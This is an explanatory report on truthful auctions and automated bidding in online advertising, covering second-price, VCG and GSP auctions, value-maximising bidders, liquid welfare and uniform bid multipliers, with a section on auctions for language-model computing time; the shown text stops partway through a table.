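# Truthful auctions and automated bidding in online advertising

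## What is a truthful auction, and how do automated bidders buy ads?

Many search engines, social networks and other websites sell ad space by auctioning each impression, which is a single chance to show an ad to a user. When somebody types a search or opens a feed, advertisers compete in an auction that runs within moments, and the winner's ad appears.

An auction is truthful if a bidder who cares about profit can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to them. Economists developed the theory of truthful auctions from the 1960s on, assuming that bidders weigh what they get against what they pay. Software now does much of the bidding for online ads, and it tries instead to get as many clicks or sales as possible within a budget or a target cost. Researchers are still working out how much of the older theory holds for this kind of bidding.

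### The second-price rule

Suppose an impression is worth v dollars to a bidder, who pays p dollars if it wins. The bidder is quasi-linear if its payoff is v − p when it wins and zero when it loses. Paying a dollar less then raises the payoff of a winning bidder as much as a dollar of extra value does.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a quasi-linear bidder who bids its full value earns nothing. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) gives an example with two advertisers who value a click at $3 and $2. If both bid those amounts, the $3 advertiser wins, pays $3 and has a payoff of zero. If it bid $2.01 instead, it would still win and have a payoff of 99 cents, but it has to guess the rival's bid to know that $2.01 is enough.

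A second-price auction also gives the item to the highest bidder, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. In Chen's example, the $3 advertiser can bid $3, pay $2 and gain $1, and no other bid would have earned it more. The economist William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961, and many authors call it the Vickrey auction.

A winning bidder pays the highest rival bid, r, so its own bid determines only whether it wins at that price. A quasi-linear bidder with value v wants to win when r is below v and lose when r is above v, and bidding v achieves both. The table gives the payoffs for a bidder whose true value is $5.

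| Highest rival bid | Bid $3 (too low) | Bid $5 (true value) | Bid $7 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $4 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $6 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |
| $8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The low bid hurts the bidder only when the rival bids between $3 and $5, because the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. The high bid hurts only when the rival bids between $5 and $7, because the bidder then pays more than the item is worth. The truthful bid does at least as well as the others in every row, so the bidder doesn't need to predict what others will do. However, the −$1 is a loss only to a bidder that minds paying $6 for an item worth $5.

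### Which other auctions are truthful?

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, answered this for the case where a single number, the value of the item, describes each bidder. Hold the rivals' bids fixed, and let x(b) be the chance of winning with a bid of b and p(b) the expected payment. The auction is truthful exactly when two things hold. The chance x(b) must never fall as b rises, and the payment must be

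p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt,

on the usual assumption that a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. Myerson's own statement averages over the values that rivals might have. A set of lecture notes, Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), proves the version given here, which holds for every possible set of rival bids.

The proof compares two possible values, a low one L and a high one H. If truth is best in both cases, a bidder with value H gains nothing by bidding L, and a bidder with value L gains nothing by bidding H:

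H·x(H) − p(H) ≥ H·x(L) − p(L)

L·x(L) − p(L) ≥ L·x(H) − p(H)

Rearranging the two lines traps the difference in payments between two bounds:

H·[x(H) − x(L)] ≥ p(H) − p(L) ≥ L·[x(H) − x(L)]

Since H is larger than L, the outer terms can be in this order only if x(H) is at least as large as x(L), which is the first condition. As H shrinks towards L, the bounds converge, so any small rise in the chance of winning at a bid of t must add t times that rise to the payment. Adding up these increases in payment for bids from zero to b gives the formula.

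The second-price auction is a special case. With a rival bid of $4, x(t) is 0 below $4 and 1 above it, so a bidder who bids $5 pays 5 − (5 − 4) = $4. The formula leaves the auctioneer very little freedom. Once the rule is that the highest bidder always wins, and that a losing bidder pays nothing, the second-highest bid is the only truthful price. A first-price auction picks the same winner and charges something else, so it cannot be truthful. (Google nevertheless moved its ad exchange to first-price rules in 2019.)

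### Several ad slots at once

A search page usually has room for more than one ad, and the higher positions draw more clicks. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, or VCG, extends the second-price rule to this case. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, and charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. This loss is the value the others would have received if the winner had not taken part, minus the value they actually receive.

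Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, explains why a bidder does best under this rule by reporting its true value. The bidder's payoff equals its own true value plus the values everyone else reports, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. The auctioneer chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values. If the bidder reports its true value, that outcome also maximises its payoff, while any other report could lead the auctioneer to choose a worse outcome for the bidder.

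Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, give an example with two slots that receive 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $10 advertiser takes the top slot. Without it, the $4 advertiser would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth $400, and the $2 advertiser would take the second slot and gain 100 clicks, worth $200. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $600 under VCG. The $4 advertiser displaces only the $2 advertiser and pays $200.

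Myerson's formula gives the same $600 if x stands for clicks instead of the chance of winning. A bid under $2 brings no clicks, a bid between $2 and $4 brings 100, and a bid above $4 brings 200. So the top advertiser pays $2 for each of its first 100 clicks and $4 for each of the 100 extra clicks it gets from the better slot.

Search engines adopted a simpler rule, the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. The winner of each slot pays the next-highest bid for every click. In the same example, the top advertiser pays $4 for each of the 200 clicks, or $800 in total. Google introduced the rule in February 2002, and over 98% of its $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 came from GSP auctions, according to Edelman and colleagues.

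GSP is truthful with one slot, where it is the same as the second-price auction, but not with several, although Google's publicity at the time appealed to Vickrey's work. Edelman and colleagues show this by raising the second slot's clicks from 100 to 199. If everybody bids truthfully, the $10 advertiser pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592, which is $392 more for one fewer click. Under VCG the same advertiser would pay $402 for the top slot (199 clicks at $2 and one at $4) and keep $1,598, so it would have no reason to drop to the second slot.

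In the original example, with 100 clicks in the second slot, none of the three advertisers could gain by changing its truthful GSP bid. Whether truthful bidding is safe therefore depends on the click rates and the other bids, and a bidder has to know both to tell. Edelman and colleagues, and Varian independently, found that GSP still has an equilibrium, a set of bids that no advertiser can gain by changing alone, in which advertisers get the same slots at the same prices as under VCG. But the bids in this equilibrium are not the advertisers' true values, so someone has to calculate them.

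### From an advertiser's goal to a bid

Advertisers used to enter such bids themselves, for instance one for each group of keywords. In auto-bidding, the advertiser sets a goal and some limits, and software called a bidding agent turns them into a bid in each auction. The agent may belong to the ad platform or to an outside firm. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes adoption by advertisers as strong. It gives no figure, and Google sells such tools, so this is weak evidence of how widely advertisers use them.

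Chen follows one campaign through LinkedIn's system. The advertiser wants clicks from machine learning engineers. Its only task in the first layer is to enter that goal, a budget of $1,000, start and end dates, and, optionally, a condition such as a cost of no more than $2 a click.

The second layer starts whenever a user opens LinkedIn. The system checks whether the user fits the campaign's audience. A machine learning model then predicts how likely the user is to click on the ad. The bidding software chooses a bid, considering the remaining budget, the size of the audience and the cost limit.

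The third layer is the auction. It ranks ads by their expected revenue from a thousand showings, which is the bid per click times the predicted click rate times 1,000. An agent that bids $1.50 for an ad with a predicted click rate of 2% scores $30, and beats one that bids $2 for an ad with a rate of 1%, which scores $20. The auction fills the slots in order of score, and the platform charges for the impression, the click or the sale, depending on the contract. Real systems have more stages, as Chen points out, because no platform can run its most compute-intensive prediction models on every ad for every user.

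Advertisers see the running totals and can change their settings. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this step in its account of the process and emphasizes that advertisers judge the cumulative result of the campaign, not the outcome of any one auction. So the advertiser's limits apply to sums over thousands of impressions, while the agent has to bid on each impression separately.

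The products differ mainly in the kind of limit the advertiser sets. The oldest is budget optimisation, where the advertiser sets a daily budget and the agent buys as many clicks as it can. With a target cost per acquisition (target CPA), the agent tries to get as many sales or sign-ups as possible while keeping their average cost at or below a set figure. With a target return on ad spend (target ROAS), it tries to maximise the total value of sales while keeping the average sales value per dollar spent at or above a set figure, so a $200 order counts for more than a $20 one.

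A current example is *Autobid*, from the ad-serving software company Kevel. The advertiser enters a budget, a maximum bid and a target ROAS, and the software bids higher while the ad is ahead of its target and lower while it is behind. Some products require even less input. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) describes Google's Universal App Campaigns, in which advertisers chose no keywords or audience and supplied only goals such as a target cost per installation.

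### The value maximiser's problem

All of these products fit one mathematical form. Number the impressions j = 1, 2, …, m. Let vⱼ be the value that the agent predicts for impression j, in clicks, sales or dollars of sales. Let xⱼ be 1 if the agent wins that impression and 0 if it does not, and let pⱼ be what it pays. The agent's task is to

maximise Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ B (the budget constraint)

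and Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ T · Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ (the ROI constraint).

B is the budget, and T is the highest acceptable average cost per unit of value. A bidder with this objective is called a value maximiser. The limits restrict its payments, but its goal doesn't include them, so within those limits, paying less helps only by leaving room to buy more.

Some papers write the ROI constraint as a ceiling on spend relative to value, and others write it as a floor on value relative to spend. This report follows Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, who define target CPA as a ceiling T on total spend divided by total conversions, so the constraint is spend ≤ T × value. A later survey by Aggarwal and colleagues requires value to be at least τ times spend, and Xing and colleagues require value divided by payment to be at least R. These are the same constraint, with T = 1/τ = 1/R, but raising T loosens it, while raising τ or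 R tightens it. A target CPA of $20 means T = 20. A target ROAS of 4, or four dollars of sales for each dollar of advertising, means T = 0.25.

A value maximiser may buy impressions that the quasi-linear bidder of the older theory would refuse. For example, three batches of impressions might each bring ten sales and cost $100, $250 and $350. A quasi-linear bidder who values a sale at $20 buys only the first batch, because the second would cost $250 and bring $200 of value. A value maximiser with T = 20 buys the first two. It spends $350 on 20 sales, an average of $17.50, because the savings on the first batch cover the excess on the second. The third batch would raise the average to $23.33, so it stops there. With a budget of $300 as well, it buys the first batch and four-fifths of the second, for 18 sales.

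To win the second batch in a second-price auction, this agent has to bid at least $25 for a sale, although its target is $20. If it bid its target as if that were its value, it would win half as many sales as its limits allow. So the argument behind the payoff table does not apply to this agent. But Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that if the auction is truthful for quasi-linear bidders, the agent can come within a few impressions of the best possible result by multiplying all its values by one well-chosen number.

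### Measuring efficiency with liquid welfare

Economists usually judge an auction by its social welfare, the total value that bidders receive, but this measure is less useful when bidders have budgets. In *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013) prove that for a divisible good and n bidders, no truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/n of the highest possible social welfare, even when the auctioneer knows every budget. Giving the good away to a random bidder achieves the same guarantee. This is because if two bidders each have a budget of $1, the auctioneer can't charge enough to distinguish one who values the good at $1,000 from one who values it at $1 million.

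They proposed liquid welfare instead, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. It is the most revenue that a seller with full knowledge of every bidder could extract from a given allocation. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta extended it to ROI constraints. With both limits in place, advertiser i contributes the smaller of its budget Bᵢ and Tᵢ times the value it receives:

liquid welfare = Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, Tᵢ × value received by i).

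Suppose two advertisers compete for 40 impressions, each of which would bring one sale to the winner. Advertiser A accepts up to $10 a sale and has a budget of $100. Advertiser B accepts up to $5 a sale and has a budget of $300. If A receives all 40 impressions, its target would allow a payment of $400, but its budget caps this at $100, so liquid welfare is $100. If B receives all of them, liquid welfare is $200. The best split gives A 10 impressions, enough to reach its budget, and B the other 30, for a liquid welfare of $100 + $150 = $250. Without the budget cap, the measure would be highest, at $400, if A received every impression, even though A can pay only $100.

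Since no advertiser may pay more than its limits allow, revenue can never exceed liquid welfare. The two are equal when every advertiser reaches one of its limits. Value maximisers often do, because they keep buying as long as their limits allow. This is one reason auto-bidding researchers focus more on liquid welfare than on revenue.

The measure favours those with money, and Dobzinski and Paes Leme say it would be repugnant to use it to allocate hospital beds. They argue that it suits advertising because advertisers who bring more money keep the market healthy. Researchers still use the measure, and *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) applies it to random allocations by capping each bidder's expected value at its budget.

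Maximizing liquid welfare can also conflict with truthfulness. Dobzinski and Paes Leme consider three bidders who share one divisible good. The first has a budget of $1. The second values the whole good at $1 and has a budget of 25 cents, and the third values it at $2 and has a budget of $1. If the first bidder values the good at $1.50, the split with the highest liquid welfare gives it half. If it values the good at $4, the best split gives it only a quarter, because a quarter is worth its full $1 budget and the rest adds more liquid welfare when given to the other bidders. Its share falls as its value rises, which violates Myerson's condition. For divisible goods, with budgets known to the auctioneer, they found two truthful auctions that always reach at least half of the best liquid welfare, and proved that no truthful auction can guarantee more than three-quarters.

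## Why can an automated bidder simply multiply its values by one number?

A value maximiser's budget and return target link all of its auctions, because money spent on one impression is no longer available for another. The 2019 theorem of Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta shows why, when the auction is truthful, multiplying every value by one number still does nearly as well as calculating each bid separately.

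The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the agent buys impressions at known prices instead of bidding for them. It then shows that the agent wins almost the same impressions in a truthful auction by bidding the right multiple of its values.

### Buying impressions at known prices

In a second-price auction, an agent's bid does not affect the price it pays for an impression it wins. As long as rivals keep their bids fixed, each impression therefore has a set price for the agent, like an item in a shop.

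Suppose an agent has no budget constraint and a target of T = 1, so its total spend cannot exceed the total value of the impressions it wins. Four impressions are for sale.

| Impression | Value | Price (highest rival bid) | Price per unit of value | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $4 | 0.40 | 6 |
| B | 6 | $5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| C | 4 | $6 | 1.50 | −2 |
| D | 3 | $9 | 3.00 | −6 |

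If the agent bids its true values, it wins A and B and spends $9 for a value of 16. This leaves $7 of room under its return target. C costs only $2 more than it is worth, so the agent can afford it too, for a total value of 20 at $15. To win C, the agent has to bid more than C's true value. With a multiplier of 2, it bids $20, $12, $8 and $6, and wins A, B and C.

The agent now has $5 of room left. D costs $6 more than it is worth, so buying it would break the limit by $1. If the agent could buy five-sixths of D, it would use up the remaining room and reach a value of 22.5 for $22.50. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with four items, where an agent increases its value from 8 to 15 by raising its bids by a sixth.

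When the agent can buy fractions of impressions, its best plan is to buy them in order of price per unit of value, lowest first, until its budget or return target prevents it from buying more. Suppose it instead bought an impression with a high price per unit of value and skipped one with a low price per unit of value. It could buy less of the first and spend the money saved on the second. This would increase its value without changing its spend, so it would still meet both its budget and its return target. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) uses this swap in one of its proofs.

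The best plan therefore has a cut-off k. The agent buys every impression whose price is below k times its value, none whose price is above that, and perhaps part of one whose price is equal to it. An agent that bids k times its value in a second-price auction wins whenever the price is below its bid, so it can carry out the plan without looking at any prices if it knows k. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, likewise describe the bid multiplier as a threshold on the ratio of value to price.

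### Calculating the multiplier from dual prices

The ranking argument doesn't show how k depends on the agent's limits, and it covers only one ad slot. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta fill both gaps with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under limits that are also sums. For one slot, the agent's linear program is the value maximiser's problem from the previous section, except that xⱼ can be any fraction from 0 to 1. The agent pays pⱼxⱼ for impression j, where pⱼ is its set price.

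Every linear program has a dual program, which assigns a dual price to each constraint. This price is the extra value the agent could obtain if the constraint were one dollar looser. Let α_B be the dual price of the budget constraint and α_R that of the ROI constraint. A constraint with room to spare has a dual price of zero, since loosening it further would not help.

In the example, an extra dollar of room under the return target would let the agent buy another sixth of D, which is worth 3/6 = 0.5. So α_R = 0.5. There is no budget constraint, so α_B = 0.

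The dual program is to

minimise α_B·B + Σⱼ δⱼ

subject to δⱼ ≥ vⱼ − α_B·pⱼ − α_R·(pⱼ − T·vⱼ),

with no variable below zero. The right-hand side of the constraint is the net gain from impression j. It starts with the value vⱼ and subtracts a charge for the budget that the impression uses. It then subtracts a charge for the room it uses under the return target, which becomes a credit if the impression costs less than T times its value. Collecting the terms in vⱼ and pⱼ gives

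net gain = (1 + T·α_R)·vⱼ − (α_R + α_B)·pⱼ.

The two programs have the same optimal total, and their optimal solutions satisfy a condition called complementary slackness. Under this condition, the agent buys an impression in full if its net gain is positive and skips it if the net gain is negative. It can buy a fraction only if the net gain is zero.

The net gain is positive when the price pⱼ is below

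bⱼ = vⱼ · (1 + T·α_R) / (α_R + α_B).

In this bidding formula, T and the two dual prices are the same for every impression, so the bid is the value times a single number.

With T = 1, α_R = 0.5 and α_B = 0, the multiplier is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The agent bids $30, $18, $12 and $9 against prices of $4, $5, $6 and $9, so it wins A, B and C and ties on D. The net gains are 13, 6.5, 3 and 0. Their sum, the dual total, is 22.5, which equals the value of the fractional plan. No plan can exceed the dual total, so the agent cannot do better than 22.5 at these prices.

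### The agent as a quasi-linear bidder

The formula also explains why an auction designed for quasi-linear bidders suits an agent that isn't quasi-linear. Dividing the net gain from impression j by α_R + α_B, which is the same for all impressions, gives k·vⱼ − pⱼ, where k is the multiplier. This is the payoff of a quasi-linear bidder who values impression j at k·vⱼ dollars.

A value maximiser cares about payments only because each one uses up some of its budget, or some of the room under its return target, that could have gone towards other impressions. The dual prices measure the value of those forgone impressions. Once the bidder takes this into account, it faces the same trade-off between value and money as a quasi-linear bidder with rescaled values. In a truthful auction, a quasi-linear bidder does best by bidding its value, so the value maximiser does best by bidding its rescaled value.

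This division of labour is convenient for an ad platform because the auction needs only one number from each bidder for each impression. The auctioneer doesn't have to know the agent's budget, its target or even what kind of bidder it is.

### How a budget changes the bid

With only an ROI constraint, the formula becomes b = (T + 1/α_R)·v. The multiplier is always above T, so the agent bids more than its target for each unit of value. Paes Leme and colleagues explain this by imagining that an agent with T = 1 slowly raises its multiplier. Each impression it gains before the multiplier reaches 1 costs less than its value and adds room under the target, which the agent can use for later impressions that cost more than their value. The agent should keep raising the multiplier until that room is gone, which cannot happen before the multiplier reaches 1.

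With only a budget constraint, the formula becomes b = v/α_B, and the multiplier can be high or low depending on how much the budget can buy. If neither constraint ever binds, both dual prices are zero and the formula gives no finite bid. The agent can then afford everything, so it can bid arbitrarily high.

The method also works for a quasi-linear bidder with a budget, who wants to maximise value minus payment but may not spend more than B. Payments now matter to this bidder for their own sake as well as for the budget, so the net gain is vⱼ − (1 + α_B)·pⱼ and the bid is

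b = v/(1 + α_B).

In their survey, Aggarwal and colleagues credit this formula to 2015 work by Balseiro and others. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) derives it for rival bids that vary at random, so the bidder doesn't need to know every price in advance. The multiplier in that paper never exceeds 1, because a quasi-linear bidder gains nothing from an impression that costs more than its value.

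The table applies these formulas to the four impressions above and gives the best plan when the agent can buy fractions.

| Bidder | Limits | Dual prices | Multiplier | Purchases | Value | Spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value maximiser | T = 1, no budget | α_R = 0.5 | 3 | A, B, C, 5/6 of D | 22.5 | $22.50 |
| Value maximiser | T = 1, budget $12 | α_B = 0.67 | 1.5 | A, B, 1/2 of C | 18 | $12 |
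| Value maximiser | T = 1, budget $6 | α_B = 1.2 | 0.83 | A, 2/5 of B | 12.4 | $6 |
| Quasi-linear | Budget $12 | α_B = 0 | 1 | A, B | 16 | $9 |
| Quasi-linear | Budget $6 | α_B = 0.2 | 0.83 | A, 2/5 of B | 12.4 | $6 |

With a budget of $6, the value maximiser and the quasi-linear bidder make the same bids, because both run out of money before they have bought every impression worth more than its price. With $12, the quasi-linear bidder stops after B and keeps $3, while the value maximiser spends the $3 on half of C. So an observer can't tell from the bids alone what an agent with a tight budget is trying to maximise.

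### What the theorem guarantees

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that, for any number k of constraints, an agent using the bidding formula obtains at least the optimal value minus the value of 2k impressions, and violates each constraint by at most 2k impressions, if and only if the auction is truthful. The optimal value is the value of the best plan that can include fractions of impressions, so it is at least as high as the value of any plan made of whole impressions.

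The shortfall comes entirely from ties. The linear program can split an impression whose net gain is zero, but in a real auction the agent either wins or loses the whole impression. In the example, the agent ties on D when its multiplier is exactly 3. If it loses the tie, it gets a value of 20 for $15, which is 2.5 below the fractional optimum. If it wins, it gets a value of 23 for $24 and exceeds its limit by $1. Any multiplier above 1.5 and below 3 avoids the tie and wins A, B and C, the best set of whole impressions.

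When an auction has several slots, the agent can also be indifferent between two of them. The proof allows for at most |C| impressions where the bid equals the price and at most |C| where two slots are equally good, for a total of 2|C|. (A summary earlier in the paper gives |C|, but the theorem has 2|C|.) These numbers are small because every tie is an equation that the dual prices have to satisfy, and |C| prices can satisfy only |C| independent equations. This step assumes that the values and prices contain no coincidences that would create extra ties.

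The bound of 2|C| is looser than it needs to be in the most common case, which has one slot, a budget and a return target. The bound is then four impressions, but the agent has a single multiplier, so it can tie on only one impression unless two have the same price per unit of value.

Losing a few impressions matters little to a campaign that buys thousands of similar ones, but it can matter a lot when one impression is worth more than all the others together. Suppose an agent with a budget of $100 can buy a small impression with a value of 3 for $1 and a large one with a value of 100 for $100. It should buy only the large one, but any multiplier high enough to win the large impression also wins the small one, and together they cost $101. If the agent cannot exceed its budget, the best it can do with one multiplier is to win the small impression, for a value of 3. The theorem still holds,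 since this is within one impression of the optimum, but the agent has lost 97% of the value it could have had.

At the opposite extreme, every impression in a campaign is tiny compared to the total. Alimohammadi and colleagues model this case with a continuous range of impressions, which they cut into small pieces, treating each piece as one impression. The 2019 theorem then implies that an agent with one constraint loses at most the value of two pieces by bidding uniformly. This loss goes to zero as the pieces shrink, so uniform bidding is optimal in this model. Online advertising is usually closer to this case than to the $100 example.

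The 2019 formula also covers constraints under which the bid is not simply a multiple of the value. Some advertisers set a maximum average cost per click, M, as well as a target cost per sale. If v is the expected number of sales from a click and α_M is the dual price of the click limit, the bid for a click is

b = (v + α_R·T·v + α_M·M) / (α_R + α_M).

This bid is a multiple of v plus a constant. The agent still needs only two numbers for the whole campaign, but it now bids something even for a click with almost no chance of leading to a sale, because cheap clicks lower the average cost per click. Strictly uniform bidding, with one multiplier and no added constant, therefore applies to budgets and return targets.

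### Why the auction has to be truthful

When a query has several ad slots, the net gain for each slot is proportional to the clicks it brings times the difference between the agent's bid and the price per click. The linear program assigns the agent the slot where this product is highest. A truthful auction does the same, because a quasi-linear bidder whose true value equaled the bid would also want that slot. In an auction that is not truthful, some bids get the agent a different slot from the one in the optimal plan, which is the "only if" half of the theorem.

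The GSP example from the previous section, with slots that bring 200 and 199 clicks, shows the mismatch. If the formula gives the agent a bid of $10 a click, GSP puts it in the top slot, where it pays $402 more than in the second slot for one extra click. At these prices, the optimal plan is to take the second slot. Under VCG, the extra click costs $4, so the agent is right to take the top slot.

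In a first-price auction, the agent can win the right impressions and still pay too much for them. Suppose the four impressions from the first example are sold under first-price rules and the rivals bid the same amounts. With a multiplier of 2, the agent wins A, B and C, as it did under second-price rules. But it now pays its own bids of $20, $12 and $8, a total of $40 for a value of 20.

An agent that bids k times its value in every first-price auction spends k times the value it wins. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) points out that when T = 1, such an agent cannot use a multiplier above 1 without breaking its limit. At a multiplier of 1, it wins only A and B, for a total value of 16. If it can choose each bid separately, it can bid just over $4, $5 and $6 and win A, B and C, for a total value of 20, while spending little more than $15. These bids are about 0.4,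 0.83 and 1.5 times the values, so no single multiplier produces them.

Alimohammadi and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally when impressions are tiny. In first-price auctions, the agent's best response is to match the highest rival bid whenever that bid is below a fixed multiple of its own value, and to bid zero otherwise. One number still determines which impressions to buy, but the agent must also predict the highest rival bid on each of them. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) adds that value maximisers competing with each other under first-price rules may use different multipliers in different auctions and may choose them at random.

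*Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared the formats in simulations with synthetic data. Letting the agents depart further from uniform bidding lowered welfare under first-price rules and GSP but had no effect under VCG. This fits the theorem, since an agent under VCG can gain almost nothing from a second multiplier.

Uniform bidding can still do fairly well in an auction that is not truthful. *Autobidding with Constraints* cites earlier work on budgets in which simple uniform strategies reach a constant share of the optimum under any auction. *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising* (2008) gives this share as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for strategies that use the same bid for all keywords and sometimes switch at random between two such bids. Paes Leme and colleagues note that the results were much better in practical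 cases. Multiplying by one number can therefore be a reasonable shortcut in other auctions, but only a truthful auction always brings the agent within a few impressions of the best result.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The theorem treats the rivals' bids as fixed. In a real market, an agent's bids set the prices that its rivals pay, and the rivals may adjust their own multipliers in response. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), an agent with a budget updates its multiplier by a simple fixed rule, so its rival can always predict the multiplier. In second-price auctions, a multiplier is the best strategy for this agent if the rival draws its bids from a distribution that doesn't react to the agent, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a rival that exploits its predictions.

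The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the value of each impression. In practice, the value is a machine learning model's prediction of clicks or sales, and the harm from errors depends on whether the agent has a return target or only a budget. Suppose the predictions in the example are all 20% too high. The four impressions then have a predicted total value of 27.6, which appears to meet the return target, so the agent buys them all for $24. Their true value is 23, so the agent misses the target. The same error is harmless if the agent has only a budget, because the ranking of the impressions stays the same and the agent buys the same ones with a slightly lower multiplier. Errors that affect some impressions more than others are harmful in both cases, because they change the ranking.

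Finally, the agent needs the optimal dual prices, or at least the multiplier that they produce. Calculating them directly would require every price and value in the campaign, including those of auctions that haven't happened yet. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, agents in practice estimate the dual prices from past data and correct them as the campaign goes on. Whether this works when many agents do it at once is a separate problem, as is the question of whether their multipliers can all be optimal at the same time. (The 2019 paper proves that they can, under some technical conditions.)

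In the theorem, "truthful" describes how the auction would treat a quasi-linear bidder. The value maximiser in the example does not bid its true values. With a multiplier of 2, it bids $8 for an impression worth 4.

The theorem also covers only one agent's result, not the efficiency of the market. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta show in the same paper that when all agents bid this way, the outcome can lose up to half of the liquid welfare. The theorem also takes the budget and the target as given, but Alimohammadi and colleagues found that an advertiser can sometimes gain by misreporting them to its agent, even though the auction is truthful.

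### Bidding for AI computing time

The same reasoning applies to any good that people buy repeatedly in truthful auctions. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses it to allocate computing time on large language models. When a provider receives more requests than its servers can handle, it has to decide which to answer first. Most major providers currently sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers. The paper proposes that users bid for their place in the queue instead.

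In their design, the server collects waiting requests into batches and uses the bids to order each batch. A bid is the amount a user would pay to move a request from the back of the batch to the front, and a partial move is valued at a proportional share of that amount. The server keeps requests that begin with the same text together so that it can reuse some of its earlier computation. The bids affect only the order of these groups and of the requests within them. Users pay VCG prices, so a quasi-linear user does best in any single batch by bidding its true value.

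But most users send many requests and may have a single budget for all of them. If such a user bids truthfully in every batch, the money could run out before the most urgent requests arrive. Harris and colleagues therefore give each user a bidding agent that bids v/(1 + μ), where μ is the agent's current estimate of the dual price of the budget. This is the formula for a quasi-linear bidder with a budget. The agent starts with μ = 0, raises it after a batch in which it overspends its target, and lowers it after a batch in which it underspends.

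To show that this works under VCG, they note that with the other bids fixed, the auction offers the user a menu of queue positions, each with a price. VCG always picks the option with the highest reported value minus payment. If the agent reports v/(1 + μ), VCG therefore picks the option with the highest value minus (1 + μ) times the payment, which is what an agent that prices its budget at μ should choose.

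Suppose a batch has three unrelated requests. A user would pay $3 to move from the back to the front, and the rivals bid $1 and $2.50. The middle position is worth $1.50 to the user and the front is worth $3. VCG charges 50 cents for the middle and $1.75 for the front. If μ = 0, the agent bids $3 and gets the front, for a payoff of $1.25, compared with $1 for the middle. If μ = 1, each dollar spent also reduces the user's payoff in other batches by a dollar. The payoff is then $3 − 2 × $1.75 = −$0.50 for the front and $1.50 − 2 × $0.50 = $0.50 for the middle. The agent bids $1.50, which beats only the $1 rival, and gets the middle position, which has the highest payoff.

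Harris and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall against the best bids in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of batches, so the average shortfall per batch shrinks towards zero. This holds if the requests, values and rival bids in each batch come independently from the same distribution, which excludes rivals that adapt to the agent. The proof builds on work by Balseiro and others on spending a limited resource over time.

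When every user has such an agent, each agent can do well for itself while the queue becomes less efficient. The order of requests would stay the same if all agents used the same multiplier, but a user with a tight budget scales its bids down further than others do, so its urgent requests may end up behind less urgent ones. In a simulation with 60 batches, total welfare was about 10% lower on average than in single auctions without budgets to manage. The requests in these experiments came from real test data for language models, but the users' values were random, so the size of the loss for actual customers is unknown.

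## Do advertisers really maximise value under limits instead of profit?

The 2019 theorem holds for any agent that maximises value within a budget and a return target, whatever the advertiser using it wants. If advertisers want profit, though, results about value maximisers describe their software better than their own goals. One way to test what advertisers want is to change the reserve price, the lowest bid a seller will accept, and see what happens to the bids.

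### How bids respond to reserve prices

In a second-price auction with a reserve, the winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher. The reserve works like one more rival bid, so a quasi-linear bidder still does best by bidding its value. If the reserve rises, the bidder may lose some impressions but has no reason to change its bids.

An agent with a return target does have a reason to change its bids when the reserve rises. In the previous section's example, impressions A to D have values of 10, 6, 4 and 3 and prices of $4, $5, $6 and $9. A reserve of $7 raises the first three prices to $7. The agent with T = 1 now saves $3 on A instead of $6. It uses $1 of this to cover the excess of B's price over its value, and the other $2 to cover the excess on two-thirds of C. Its multiplier falls from 3 to 1.75, so its bid for A falls from $30 to $17.50.

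*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) uses data from a field experiment that set reserve prices at random on Google's ad exchange, AdX. A significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserves went up. A seasonal change in demand is an unlikely cause, because the reserves were random. The paper shows that a minimum return on investment would explain the lower bids. This is good evidence that some buyers were not the unconstrained profit maximisers of the classical theory.

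It is weaker evidence that they were value maximisers. The table shows how five bidders would respond to the $7 reserve if they could buy fractions of impressions.

| Bidder | Multiplier with no reserve | Multiplier with a $7 reserve |
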